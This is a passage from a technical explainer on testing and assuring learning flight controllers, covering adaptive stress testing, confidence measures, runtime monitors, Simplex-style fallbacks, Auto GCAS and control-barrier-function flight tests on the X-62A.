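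Engineers have used adaptive stress testing on taxiing software, flight management systems and route planners for small drones, according to Lipkis and Agogino. *AutoODD* (2025) describes a search that used aircraft tracks from real video to look for failures in AirTrack, a vision system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft.

Lipkis and Agogino also give a good example of a bug that random testing misses. Their simulated multirotor hovers over a point, and its controller should ignore only tiny displacements. Because of a sign error, it also ignores any displacement close to a diagonal, however large. Ten million random runs produced no failures, because gusts rarely push the drone along the narrow corridors around the diagonals. A reinforcement learner found these corridors after about 10,000 runs.

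### Testing across learning histories

ACAS X and ArduCopter do not learn during operation, so each search had only one version of the system to examine, whereas a learning system has many. The farm drone had only two gains, so its team could cover the possible versions with a grid. For a network with thousands of weights, engineers have to simulate a sample of learning histories instead.

For a hypothetical survey drone with a network that keeps learning, a team might simulate 50 histories with an average of 100 flights each:

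- 20 contain the same 100 flights in different orders.
- 15 keep the same flights in the same order, but use different random seeds for gusts and sensor noise.
- 15 vary in length, from 50 to 150 flights.

The team freezes ten snapshots from each of the 50 histories and runs the same 200 scenarios on every snapshot, which makes 50 × 10 × 200 = 100,000 runs. In any one scenario, every snapshot should meet the same gusts and noise, so that any difference in results comes from the learning. If each scenario lasts one minute, the tests take about 1,667 hours of simulated flight. The 5,000 learning flights take about another 1,667 hours if each lasts 20 minutes. One computer running at 100 times real time could finish both in about 33 hours.

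Suppose 500 of the 100,000 runs fail. If all the histories were equally good, each would have about 10 failures, with most between about 4 and 16 by chance. But the same total could come from 49 histories with 4 failures each and one with 304. The average failure rate would still be 0.5%, but one drone in fifty would fail 15% of the time. The team should report the worst history as well as the average, then find out what went wrong in it. If bad histories appear mainly among the reordered flights, the operator may be able to control the order in which drones gain experience. If they appear when only the seed changes, bad luck can spoil the learning, which is harder to prevent.

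The 100,000 runs also provide limited evidence because they come from only 50 histories. Even if none of the 50 turns out badly, up to about 6% of histories could still be bad under the 3/n rule. Adding scenarios does not lower that figure. To reduce it to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 histories, drawn at random from the kinds of experience the drones will have.

### Skills that disappear

A learner can pass a test at one snapshot and fail it at a later one. The one-gain controller described earlier moves its gain halfway to 0.8 after a flight with a light load and halfway to 1.4 after a heavy one. Suppose it needs a gain of at least 1.0 to handle a heavy load safely. After many heavy flights, the gain is close to 1.4. One light flight lowers it to 1.1 and a second to 0.95, which is too low for a heavy load. Testing a snapshot every ten flights could easily miss this. It is better to take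 an extra snapshot whenever the learned values have moved by a set amount.

Neural networks can lose skills in a less predictable way, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on new experience changes weights that an older skill depended on, and nothing in the new data reveals the loss. The total score may even improve, as in these invented results for a drone that makes 40 flights in a windy spring and then 60 in a calm summer:

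| Flights completed | Crosswind landings passed, out of 20 | All scenarios passed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 160 |
| 40 | 20 | 178 |
| 70 | 17 | 184 |
| 100 | 11 | 188 |

A team that looked only at the last column would choose the final snapshot, which has lost nearly half of its crosswind landings.

Results can also vary widely between repeats of the same training procedure. In Delecki and colleagues' F-16 problem, the cross-entropy method's estimates over ten trials were 63% too high on average, with a spread of 175 percentage points. Random sampling explains part of that spread, and the method was learning to find failures rather than to fly the aircraft. The Cessna Citation trials described earlier are more relevant because the learned control policy itself varied.

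A fixed set of 200 scenarios can reveal only the lost abilities it tests. Lee and colleagues suggest using their paired search to compare a new version of a system with an old one. A team could also use it to compare two snapshots, searching for the most likely situation that the earlier snapshot handles and the later one does not.

### How a search can mislead

A search program can raise its score by exploiting errors in the simulator as well as weaknesses in the system being tested. Some of the near-collisions in the ACAS X study followed a sudden, aggressive manoeuvre towards the other aircraft. Real pilots would do this even less often than the model predicts, partly because ACAS X first warns them about nearby traffic. The simulator left out the effect of those warnings. In another case, Lee and colleagues doubted that aircraft could ever reach the starting positions. Engineers who redesign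 a system to prevent such failures may make it worse in ordinary flight, for instance by adding unnecessary alerts.

A search can also miss real failures because the simulator leaves out their causes. Lee and colleagues simulated aircraft with noiseless sensors and pilots who always followed the system's advice after a fixed delay. No search of that simulator could find a failure that begins with a noisy altitude reading or a pilot who ignores the advice.

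Many search methods also keep returning to one failure, which Delecki and colleagues identify as the main drawback of searching for individual failures. More than half of the violations AITester found on ArduCopter occurred during descent. Shrinah and colleagues reduce this repetition by collecting tests with small predicted clearances, then replacing some with tests that are still critical but make the set more varied. After understanding a failure, a team can also block it and search again from different starting points.

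An unsuccessful search does not establish that failure is unlikely. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the program found no near-collision in 2,000 runs. The 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.15% on the probability of failure, but it applies to independent random runs, and here each run depended on the ones before. Lee and colleagues say only that either no near-collision was reachable or the program failed to find one. To learn which is more likely, engineers can plant known faults in a copy of the system and count how many the program finds. If it finds only 5 out of 20, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no failure was reachable.

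### Checking the simulator against flight data

Engineers usually check a simulator by replaying recorded flights. They give it the same commands and wind as in the recording, then compare the motion it predicts with the motion the aircraft made. They should use flights that weren't used to tune the simulator, or it will look more accurate than it is.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 1 metre from obstacles, and 40 such flights show that the simulator overestimates its clearance by 0.2 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A simulated clearance of 1.5 metres then means about 1.3 metres in reality, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, the drone has a 16% chance of coming too close. At a simulated 1.8 metres, the chance is about 2%. The team could therefore treat any simulated clearance below 1.8 metres as a possible failure and examine it more closely.

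Ordinary flights rarely come near failure, so engineers can't use them to check whether the simulator is accurate near failure, where accuracy matters most. To get closer, they can fly harder manoeuvres at a safe height, or have a drone avoid an obstacle that exists only in its software. They can also take the failures found by a search, repeat them on the real flight computer connected to a simulated aircraft, and then fly the less dangerous ones.

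The assumed distribution of disturbances needs checking too, because small errors in it have large effects on the estimated probability of rare events. If gusts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, the chance of one above 10 metres per second is about 0.3 in a million. If the true standard deviation is 2.2, the chance is about 2.7 in a million, nearly ten times higher. With importance sampling, engineers can correct p(x) and recalculate the weights without running the simulations again, as long as the altered distribution they sampled from included enough strong gusts.

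Some differences appear only in flight, as engineers found with the X-62A, a modified F-16 used to test learned controllers. Aerospace Testing International reports that when Reliable Robotics flew ACAS X, the system's output changed between en-route airspace and the airspace around an airport. A company vice president called the data "nearly impossible to generate in a lab environment". The company has an interest in promoting its flight tests, but the finding gives engineers a specific behaviour to look for in their simulators.

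For a learning system, engineers should also compare what the system learns. They can run its learning rule on a series of recorded flights and on simulated copies of them, then check that the final gains or weights agree, because an error too small to notice in one flight can build up over many. For example, a simulator with perfect sensors would not have shown the gain drift described earlier.

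## Measuring confidence in a learning system during operation

Testers can examine only a sample of learning histories, so an aircraft that keeps learning will often be in an untested state. It may also meet conditions outside its experience, such as damage or unusual weather. A system that has finished learning has only the second problem. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check that inputs match the distribution identified during development, since any guarantee about performance on new data depends on that match.

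A confidence measure should show when either problem makes the learned part's output unreliable, so that the aircraft can warn the pilot or switch to a fallback controller.

### NASA's confidence tool

Gupta and Schumann describe a confidence measure for NASA's learning F-15 in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*. A fixed controller calculates the control movements from a model of the aircraft, and a neural network adds a correction when the aircraft doesn't move as commanded. The tool puts an error bar around that correction. If the tool's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the correct value lies inside the bar.

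An ordinary network has a single value for each weight. The tool treats the weights as uncertain, because many sets of weights fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. The more the outputs from these sets differ, the wider the error bar.

The standard formula for the variance of the output is

σ² = s² + gᵀA⁻¹g

The first term, s², is the variance of the noise in the measurements from which the network learns. More data does not reduce it.

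The second term comes from uncertainty about the weights. The column vector g lists the sensitivity of the output to each weight. For example, if raising a weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, its entry in g is 3. The matrix A is the curvature of the training error, scaled by the noise, and describes how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Its inverse, A⁻¹, is approximately the covariance of the weights, given the data. Where the curvature is large, the data constrain a weight tightly, so its entry in A⁻¹ is small. Multiplying A⁻¹ by g on both sides gives the resulting uncertainty in the output.

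The 95% error bar extends about 2σ on either side of the output. It relies on the errors being normally distributed and on the training error forming a smooth bowl around the trained weights.

Jacklin and colleagues see it as a strength that the tool needs only two tuning parameters, which engineers can calculate from preliminary information about the noise. They also suggest using the tool's output to stop and start the learning. The method suits small networks best because the matrix A has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries.

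### An error bar that crosses its threshold

All the numbers in this example are invented. A small network corrects the rudder by

y = w1·r + w2·b

where r is the error in the turning rate, in degrees per second, and b is the sideslip, the angle between the aircraft's heading and its motion through the air. Engineers have shown that the aircraft can tolerate a correction that is wrong by 2 degrees, so they set the alarm threshold there.

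The network has learned from 24 measurements in ordinary flight. In each, r was 1 or −1 and b was 0.15 or −0.15, in evenly balanced combinations. The noise variance is 0.06. For this simple network, each weight's curvature is the sum of its squared inputs divided by the noise variance, which gives 24/0.06 = 400 for w1 and 0.54/0.06 = 9 for w2. The sensitivities are r and b themselves, so the variance is

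σ² = 0.06 + r²/400 + b²/9

Suppose damage then pushes the aircraft into a growing sideslip while r stays at 1.

| Sideslip (degrees) | Variance from noise and w1 | Variance from w2 | Error bar (± degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 4.00 | 4.0 |

The error bar crosses the threshold at a sideslip of about 2.9 degrees, though the network's output may look normal there. The bar widens because the output now depends heavily on w2, which the earlier flights hardly tested. If the network then learns from one measurement at 6 degrees of sideslip, the error bar there shrinks to about 0.7 degrees.

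### Simulation results and the envelope tool

In Gupta and Schumann's three runs with a simulated F-15, the pilot gave a command after 1.5 seconds. In the run with a healthy aircraft, the network made a small correction, and its error bar widened briefly before narrowing. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at the moment of the command, and both the correction and the error bar were much larger. One jam took the aircraft close to its stability limit. The correction then oscillated widely, and the error bar was very wide.

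Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated the failure of a canard, a small control surface ahead of the wing, at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The error bar was narrow before the failure and wide after it, then narrowed as the pilot's further commands gave the network more data. Both papers show the error bars only as graphs and do not report how often the correct value fell inside them. The results show that the error bars respond to damage, but not that they contain the correct value 95% of the time.

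NASA's group also developed an envelope tool based on the same Bayesian methods. *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, a summary by the same team, explains that the two tools together should estimate the aircraft's handling qualities in real time, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly it. The pilot receives this information on the F-15, but an automatic planner could use it on an uncrewed aircraft. The team gives no separate results for the envelope tool.

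A pilot would want to know about handling as well as the network's error bar, because a network can settle on a good correction for an aircraft that is still harder to fly than before. In their simulations, after the network had fully adapted to damage, the delay in the aircraft's pitch response was 0.026 seconds, compared with 0.005 seconds for the healthy aircraft, and its damping had fallen from 1.1 to 0.63.

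### Novelty detection on inputs

A novelty detector checks whether current inputs resemble the training data, without using the network's weights. The simplest version gives each input a permitted range, but it misses unusual combinations. In level flight, for example, a fast aircraft usually has a low angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Suppose the correlation between the two is −0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, each is unremarkable, but together they suggest a hard pull-up or a much heavier aircraft. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, puts this combination 6.7 standard deviations from the centre of the data.

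The term gᵀA⁻¹g is a similar distance, but it uses the output's sensitivities instead of the raw inputs. An unfamiliar input that has no effect on the output leaves the error bar unchanged, while a novelty detector would raise a false alarm. But a novelty detector can work with a network of any size, including one whose supplier keeps the weights secret.

### Stability monitors and fused scores

Another kind of monitor checks whether the learning is settling. It tracks measurable quantities, such as the tracking error and how fast the weights are changing, because it cannot directly use the quantity V from the stability proof, which depends on the unknown correct gain. This monitor can detect oscillating weights even when every input is familiar.

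A group at West Virginia University combined several monitors of this kind into one score, using data from an F-15 flight simulator. One of their methods, Dempster-Shafer theory, has each monitor divide a total weight of 1 among "safe", "unsafe" and "don't know". Dempster's rule multiplies the weights for each pair of judgements, discards contradictory pairs and rescales the rest to add to 1. If two monitors each give 0.7 to "safe" and 0.3 to "don't know", the combined weight for "safe" is 0.91.

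That increase is justified only if the monitors are independent. If both read the same faulty sensor, their agreement adds no evidence. Dempster's rule also gives too much influence to a monitor that puts all its weight on one answer. For example, if one monitor gives 1.0 to "safe" and another gives 0.9 to "unsafe" and 0.1 to "don't know", the combined result is 1.0 for "safe", because the rule discards the contradictory pair of "safe" and "unsafe" and rescales what remains. The group used Murphy's rule, a variant that averages the monitors' weights before combining them. It gives about 0.55 for "safe" and 0.45 for "unsafe", which is far more useful as a warning.

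The group also tried fuzzy logic, which combines the outputs through written rules, and planned a display like a traffic light. They described their evidence as heuristic. A single score is easier for a pilot to read, but engineers should also record the separate outputs, since a score of 0.55 could mean that all the monitors are unsure or that two of them strongly disagree.

### Recent results in aircraft vision and control

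Most recent work concerns learned systems, especially networks that find a runway in a camera image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors for such a network on 2,212 synthetic images. The network was wrong on about 20% of them. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. The second compared four properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training images. The third checked whether the network's internal values resembled those from correct detections in training.

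| Monitor | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 77% | 20% |
| Image properties | 80% | 19% |
| Internal values | 80% | 8% |
| All three together | 52% | 39% |

The percentages here are calculated from Dario and colleagues' figures, which they give as shares of all images. Rejecting images at random would reject errors and correct results at the same rate. The image-property monitor did hardly better, rejecting 20% of errors and 19% of correct results, while the internal-value monitor was more selective.

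The image-property monitor rejected every image with heavy noise, which was reasonable because the network was wrong on 82% of them. In light fog, it caught 37% of the errors but rejected 41% of the correct results, so it did worse than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) looked for recognisable patterns in a landing network's internal values and found 512. They built a monitor that checks for 34 of these, most of which appeared consistently across four sources of runway images. Given one image with a runway and one without, the monitor scores the runway image higher about 96% of the time. If both sets of scores followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that balanced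 misses and false alarms would leave each at about 11%. The test was also fairly easy, because a missing runway is a more obvious problem than a runway corner placed a few pixels off. Valentin and colleagues note that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

Another check uses the known shape of the runway. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues train a network to give an error bar for each runway corner. They warn that these error bars can be far too narrow on unfamiliar images. Their system therefore finds the aircraft position that best fits all four corners, then checks whether the remaining mismatch is too large for the error bars to explain. When they shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the check clearly separated the faulty cases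 from normal ones. But if all the corners are wrong in the same way, they may still form a plausible runway, and the check can miss the fault. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) also gives error bars for runway corners, and uses them to calculate the uncertainty in the aircraft's estimated position.

Results are better for faults with large physical effects. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines 44 rules extracted from drone missions with a majority vote of five statistical models. On a simulated drone with engine failures, sensor failures, heavy wind and other faults, the combined method missed about 6% of anomalies and had a false positive rate of 2.3%.

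Engineers can also set a limit on the miss rate in advance. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built a monitor to warn test pilots a quarter of a second before sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. They simulated aircraft with varied characteristics until 50 flights had become unsafe, scored each unsafe flight by how closely it resembled the others, and used the ranking of those scores to set the alarm threshold. In simulation, the miss rate stayed below the limit. False alarms were fairly rare, although a simpler rule based on the predicted acceleration did even better.

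The guarantee works because a new unsafe flight is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 50 examples there are 51 places, so the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. A guarantee of 1 in 1,000 would need 999 unsafe examples. The method also assumes that the new flight comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and this assumption is hard to defend if the controller has been learning since the simulations.

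### Testing the measure itself

A confidence measure needs its own tests, starting with calibration. If 95% error bars are calibrated, about 95% of them contain the correct value. Engineers can check this for a learning controller by taking snapshots of it from many simulated learning histories. In simulation, they know the aircraft's true behaviour, so they can work out the correct output.

An overall success rate for error bars can hide frequent failures in some conditions. Suppose the correct value falls inside 882 of 900 error bars in familiar conditions and 68 of 100 in unfamiliar ones. The total is exactly 95%, but the bars fail about a third of the time in unfamiliar conditions, which are the ones the team built the measure for. The bars also need to be reasonably narrow, a property known as sharpness. An error bar of 20 degrees on every output would almost always contain the correct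 value but would be too wide to be useful.

Poor calibration also affects the false-alarm rate. Valentin and colleagues suggest widening their 2025 system's error bars by about 20% for safety-critical use. Their runway check compares eight measured coordinates with six unknowns (the aircraft's position and attitude), leaving two degrees of freedom. If the error bars were too narrow by that 20%, a threshold set for 1% false alarms would produce about 4%.

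Engineers measure detection delay by introducing a fault at a known moment and timing the alarm. A shorter delay usually means more false alarms, a trade-off that *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) studies with driving data. Suppose a monitor takes ten independent readings a second and raises an alarm whenever one is high. If each reading has a 1% chance of being high when there is no fault, false alarms come about every 10 seconds. If the monitor waits for three high readings in a row, they come about every 28 hours. But if a real fault produces a high reading only half the time, waiting for three raises the average delay from 0.2 to 1.4 seconds, which may be too long after a control surface breaks. Real readings are correlated, since one gust can affect several in a row, so false alarms would come more often than every 28 hours.

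Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when real dangers are rare. If a dangerous situation arises on one flight in 10,000, a monitor that catches 94% of these situations but raises a false alarm on 2% of other flights will produce more than 200 false alarms for every genuine one. Pilots may start to ignore the warnings. If each alarm makes a drone abandon its landing, the team also has to count the risk of the extra landing attempts.

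### Confidence in a wrong answer

The most troubling failure is when a system learns something wrong and its error bar narrows around the mistake. In the rudder example, one measurement at 6 degrees of sideslip reduced the error bar from 4 degrees to 0.7. That reduction depends on the inputs and the noise variance, not on whether the measurement is correct. If a faulty sensor makes the required correction appear 3 degrees too large, the network's output will be wrong by about 3 degrees, with an error bar of 0.7. The faulty measurement would not have looked suspicious, because it lay within the old error bar. Further measurements with the same fault would narrow the error bar again without reducing the error.

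The learning rule can also settle on a poor solution even when the data are good. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and it may stop at a local minimum even though the error is lower elsewhere. A describes only the error surface around that minimum, so a steep surface there produces a narrow error bar whether or not the solution is the best one overall. Jacklin and colleagues list this as a weakness of the confidence tool.

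They also describe how a system can lose a good model when accurate control leaves it little to learn from. The learning rule may start to relate tiny changes in the control commands to sensor noise, which drives the learned model towards zero, as if the controls had no effect on the aircraft. If the tool treats the noisy readings as new evidence, the error bar can narrow while the model gets worse.

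Engineers can check whether a network has settled on a local solution by training several copies from different starting weights and comparing their outputs. This comparison does not detect a faulty sensor, because all the copies learn from the same bad data and may agree on the same wrong answer. To catch that fault, the aircraft needs a measurement from a separate source, such as a second sensor that the learning rule never uses.

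## Limiting a learning system with monitors and a fallback controller

If a network can give a wrong output with high confidence, the aircraft needs protection that does not depend on the network. In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor limits or replaces the output of a component that engineers cannot fully verify. When the learning system is about to put the aircraft in an unsafe state, the monitor switches control to a conventional, verified fallback controller.

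The team then verifies the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller, and no longer has to prove that the learner behaves well after every possible learning history. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) describes this as shifting the burden of analysis and testing to the part that is easier to prove. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) adds that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. This is a large advantage for a controller that changes on every flight.

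The safety claim is narrower in return. A monitor that keeps a drone inside a fence supports only the claim that the drone stays inside the fence, not claims about its battery or camera. The learner stays as unpredictable as before. Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues accept this in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* because they aim to bound the unpredictability.

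### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller stands by to replace a high-performance one. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and the motto "simplicity to control complexity" to Sha in 2001. The standards body ASTM published a version for drones in 2017 and revised it in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). This edition, F3269-21, is the one ASTM lists as active. It sets out the following sequence:

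1. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible values and for readings that contradict each other.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the learner's output or both with a trigger threshold.
3. If either crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a fallback controller, and the switch passes on that controller's commands instead of the learner's.
4. The fallback controller keeps the aircraft within a wider set of bounds.
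5. When the aircraft is back inside the threshold and the learner's output is acceptable, the monitor may return control.

If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the runtime assurance has failed. The gap between the threshold and the bounds therefore has to leave enough time to detect the problem, switch to the fallback controller and recover.

The standard also limits the aircraft to conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and a fallback controller can deal with it. If a drone's monitor works in winds of up to 10 metres per second but its fallback controller works only up to 8, the drone may fly only in winds of up to 8 metres per second.

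Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the protective parts need the design assurance level that the learner's function would have required. The learner can have a lower level, but not always a very low one. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out that under current civil practice, a learned component inside a level A function must still meet level C. The team must then meet some of the DO-178C objectives it hoped to avoid, so the approach is easier to use on small drones than on airliners.

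### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot is the unverified controller in this system and, like a learning system, changes with experience.

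In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, and Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. On its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

Testing before deployment covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is below about 0.2% per recovery, if the tests were a fair sample of real emergencies. That rate would be far too high for a flight control system in constant use, but it is good enough for a device meant to act only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground, provided that it almost never acts at other times.

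The designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out how late the system could act, engineers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The engineers decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

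### When the monitor has to act

A correct switch lets the learner keep control only in states from which the fallback controller can still keep the aircraft safe. It is not enough for the aircraft to be safe now. A drone flying at 20 metres per second towards a fence 5 metres away has not crossed it, but no controller can stop it in time.

Suppose a multirotor drone flies straight at the edge of its permitted area at 20 m/s. The monitor and motors take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the fallback controller then brakes at 4 m/s². The drone covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore start responding at least 60 metres from the edge.

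That figure assumes perfect measurements, still air and a steady speed during the delay. A learner that is misbehaving may well be accelerating.

| Situation | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 20 m/s | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m |
| True speed is 1 m/s above the reading | 10.5 m | 55 m | 66 m |
| Learner accelerates at 4 m/s² during the delay | 10.5 m | 60.5 m | 71 m |
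| Tailwind cuts braking to 3 m/s² | 10 m | 67 m | 77 m |
| All three, plus a position error of 3 m | 11 m | 88 m | 102 m |

A threshold of 102 metres covers every row, but on a calm day with accurate sensors the monitor would act 42 metres, or 2.1 seconds, earlier than necessary. F-16 pilots would have called such an early activation a nuisance. The team could reduce the margin by measuring the wind, or limit the drone to 15 m/s near the edge, which would cut the basic distance from 60 metres to about 36.

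A fixed-wing drone cannot stop, so its fallback has to be a turn. At 20 m/s and 45 degrees of bank, the turn has a radius of about 41 metres. The drone needs that distance, plus 10 metres for the delay and some more to roll into the turn.

For a drone and a straight fence, engineers can work out a formula for the safe region in advance. For a jet over mountains they usually cannot, so the aircraft's computer simulates the fallback manoeuvre many times a second and checks that it still ends safely. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that first predicts where the learner's next command would put the aircraft, then simulates the fallback from there. If the fallback would fail, the monitor rejects the command. The simulation's accuracy is limited by its model of the aircraft, and errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

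Both methods depend on the aircraft's state and on what the fallback controller can do, not on the learner's weights or learning history, so the argument still holds as learning continues.

### Switching or filtering

A switch leaves the learner in full control until the last moment and then takes over completely. A filter instead adjusts each command as little as it can while keeping the aircraft safe. Engineers often build filters from a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands for which

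h' ≥ −γh

where h' is the rate of change of h, and γ is a positive number the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. A barrier function resembles the Lyapunov function in a stability proof, but it only has to keep the aircraft inside a region, and the aircraft may move freely within it.

For the drone, leaving out the delay, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the edge and v is the speed. This is the distance left over after braking. If u is the acceleration towards the edge, the condition becomes

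u ≤ 4(γh/v − 1)

With γ = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter allows the following:

| Distance to edge | What the learner may do |
|---|---|
| 130 m | Accelerate at up to 4 m/s² |
| 90 m | Hold its speed |
| 70 m | Brake at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 50 m | Brake at 4 m/s² |

A switch would allow full acceleration until 50 metres and then brake as hard as possible. The filter is gentler, but it starts to restrict the learner much earlier. It also needs a function h for which some achievable command always satisfies the condition, and such a function is hard to find for a full aircraft model. Both designs can also use a confidence measure as a trigger. The floating limiter on NASA's learning F-15 was a simpler way to bound a network's corrections.

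### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related design on the X-62A, a modified F-16. They describe the test as the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, continually simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and blends the commands for that manoeuvre with the pilot's. The fallback's share of the blend is e^(−βh), where h measures how safely the simulated manoeuvre would end and β sets how abruptly the system takes over. The share is close to zero when the aircraft is well inside the safe region and reaches 100% at the edge.

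Over five flights in September 2024, human pilots tried to break the limits. In one test they tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet. In others they rolled hard towards a virtual fence or pulled for more than the permitted 4 g. Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 test points succeeded and that the aircraft never breached an altitude limit or fence.

The system enforced the acceleration limit less well, and the aircraft exceeded it by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than the model. A larger margin would prevent this. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the fallback controller. Taking more control from the pilot would reduce the bobbing, but the team had decided against that. The system also began to intervene rather far from the minimum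 altitude.

Fourteen successes are also few enough that the true failure rate could be as high as 19%, even if the test points were a random sample. No learning controller was flying, although a pilot who is trying to break the limits probably tests the system harder than most learning controllers would. In earlier work, the same approach stopped a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h before it reached a virtual fence.

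### What to test

Hostile commands are also the right way to test the trip conditions. Since the safety claim should hold for any learner, testers can disconnect the real one and feed in the worst commands they can devise, such as full acceleration towards the fence, at the longest delay and in the strongest permitted wind. A search program like those used for adaptive stress testing can look for worse commands. If the protection holds, the result applies to every learning history, which no test of the learner itself can show. Testers still need the real learner to measure false alarms, because those depend on how it normally flies.

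ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful transients at handover. Switching gradually from one controller to the other, as Wilkinson and colleagues suggest, avoids a jolt but takes more distance. If the drone in the example increases its braking steadily to full strength over one second, it needs almost 10 metres more to stop.

A monitor that returns control too readily may switch repeatedly between the learner and the fallback. The fallback brakes a little, the drone drops below the threshold, the learner accelerates, and the monitor trips again. This wears out actuators, and alternating between two controllers can make an aircraft unstable even if each is stable alone. Designers can require a wider margin before the learner regains control, or keep the fallback in charge until the drone meets a set condition. Testers should test the system with a learner that heads for the fence every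 time it regains control.

An error in a shared sensor can defeat the whole arrangement. Suppose a satellite position error makes the drone seem 30 metres further from the edge than it is. The monitor acts when the indicated distance is 60 metres but the true distance is 30, and the drone crosses the edge at about 15.5 m/s with every component working as designed. AFRL says Auto GCAS similarly relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. Its designers therefore block automatic recoveries when a supporting system has failed. Testers should inject slow drifts as well as missing or absurd readings, because the input manager will easily catch the absurd ones.

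The last test is whether the learner adapts to the monitor. If the learning rule attributes the outcome to the learner's own command, even when the monitor overrode it, a drone that accelerates toward the fence and gets stopped may learn that doing so is harmless. An adaptive controller may keep raising its gain while the fallback is flying, as it does when an actuator reaches its stop. Engineers can pause learning during interventions or record the command that reached the motors. They should also count interventions over many simulated learning histories, and run later snapshots of the learner in simulation with the monitor off to see what it would do.

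The number of interventions matters because no fallback is perfect. If the fallback fails once in 10,000 interventions, a learner that triggers it on 2% of flights leads to one fallback failure in 500,000 flights. If the learner comes to depend on the monitor and triggers the fallback on 40% of flights, the rate rises to one in 25,000. ASTM therefore warns designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex part.

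### Functions without a simple fallback

Some functions have no simple, safe alternative. Schweiger and colleagues cite a finding that certified backup controllers will not be possible for every application. Recognising a runway from a camera image is a clear example, because the network is needed only where conventional software cannot do the task reliably.

One reply is that the fallback need not do the same job, only keep the aircraft safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about Simplex in general. An aircraft that loses track of the runway can climb away and try again, or use a radio landing aid. Airbus had both a radio landing aid and safety pilots in reserve when it tested its vision-based system. A fallback is even easier to provide on the ground. Schweiger and colleagues describe a simulated taxiing system whose monitor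 could slow or stop an aircraft that was following the centreline by camera.

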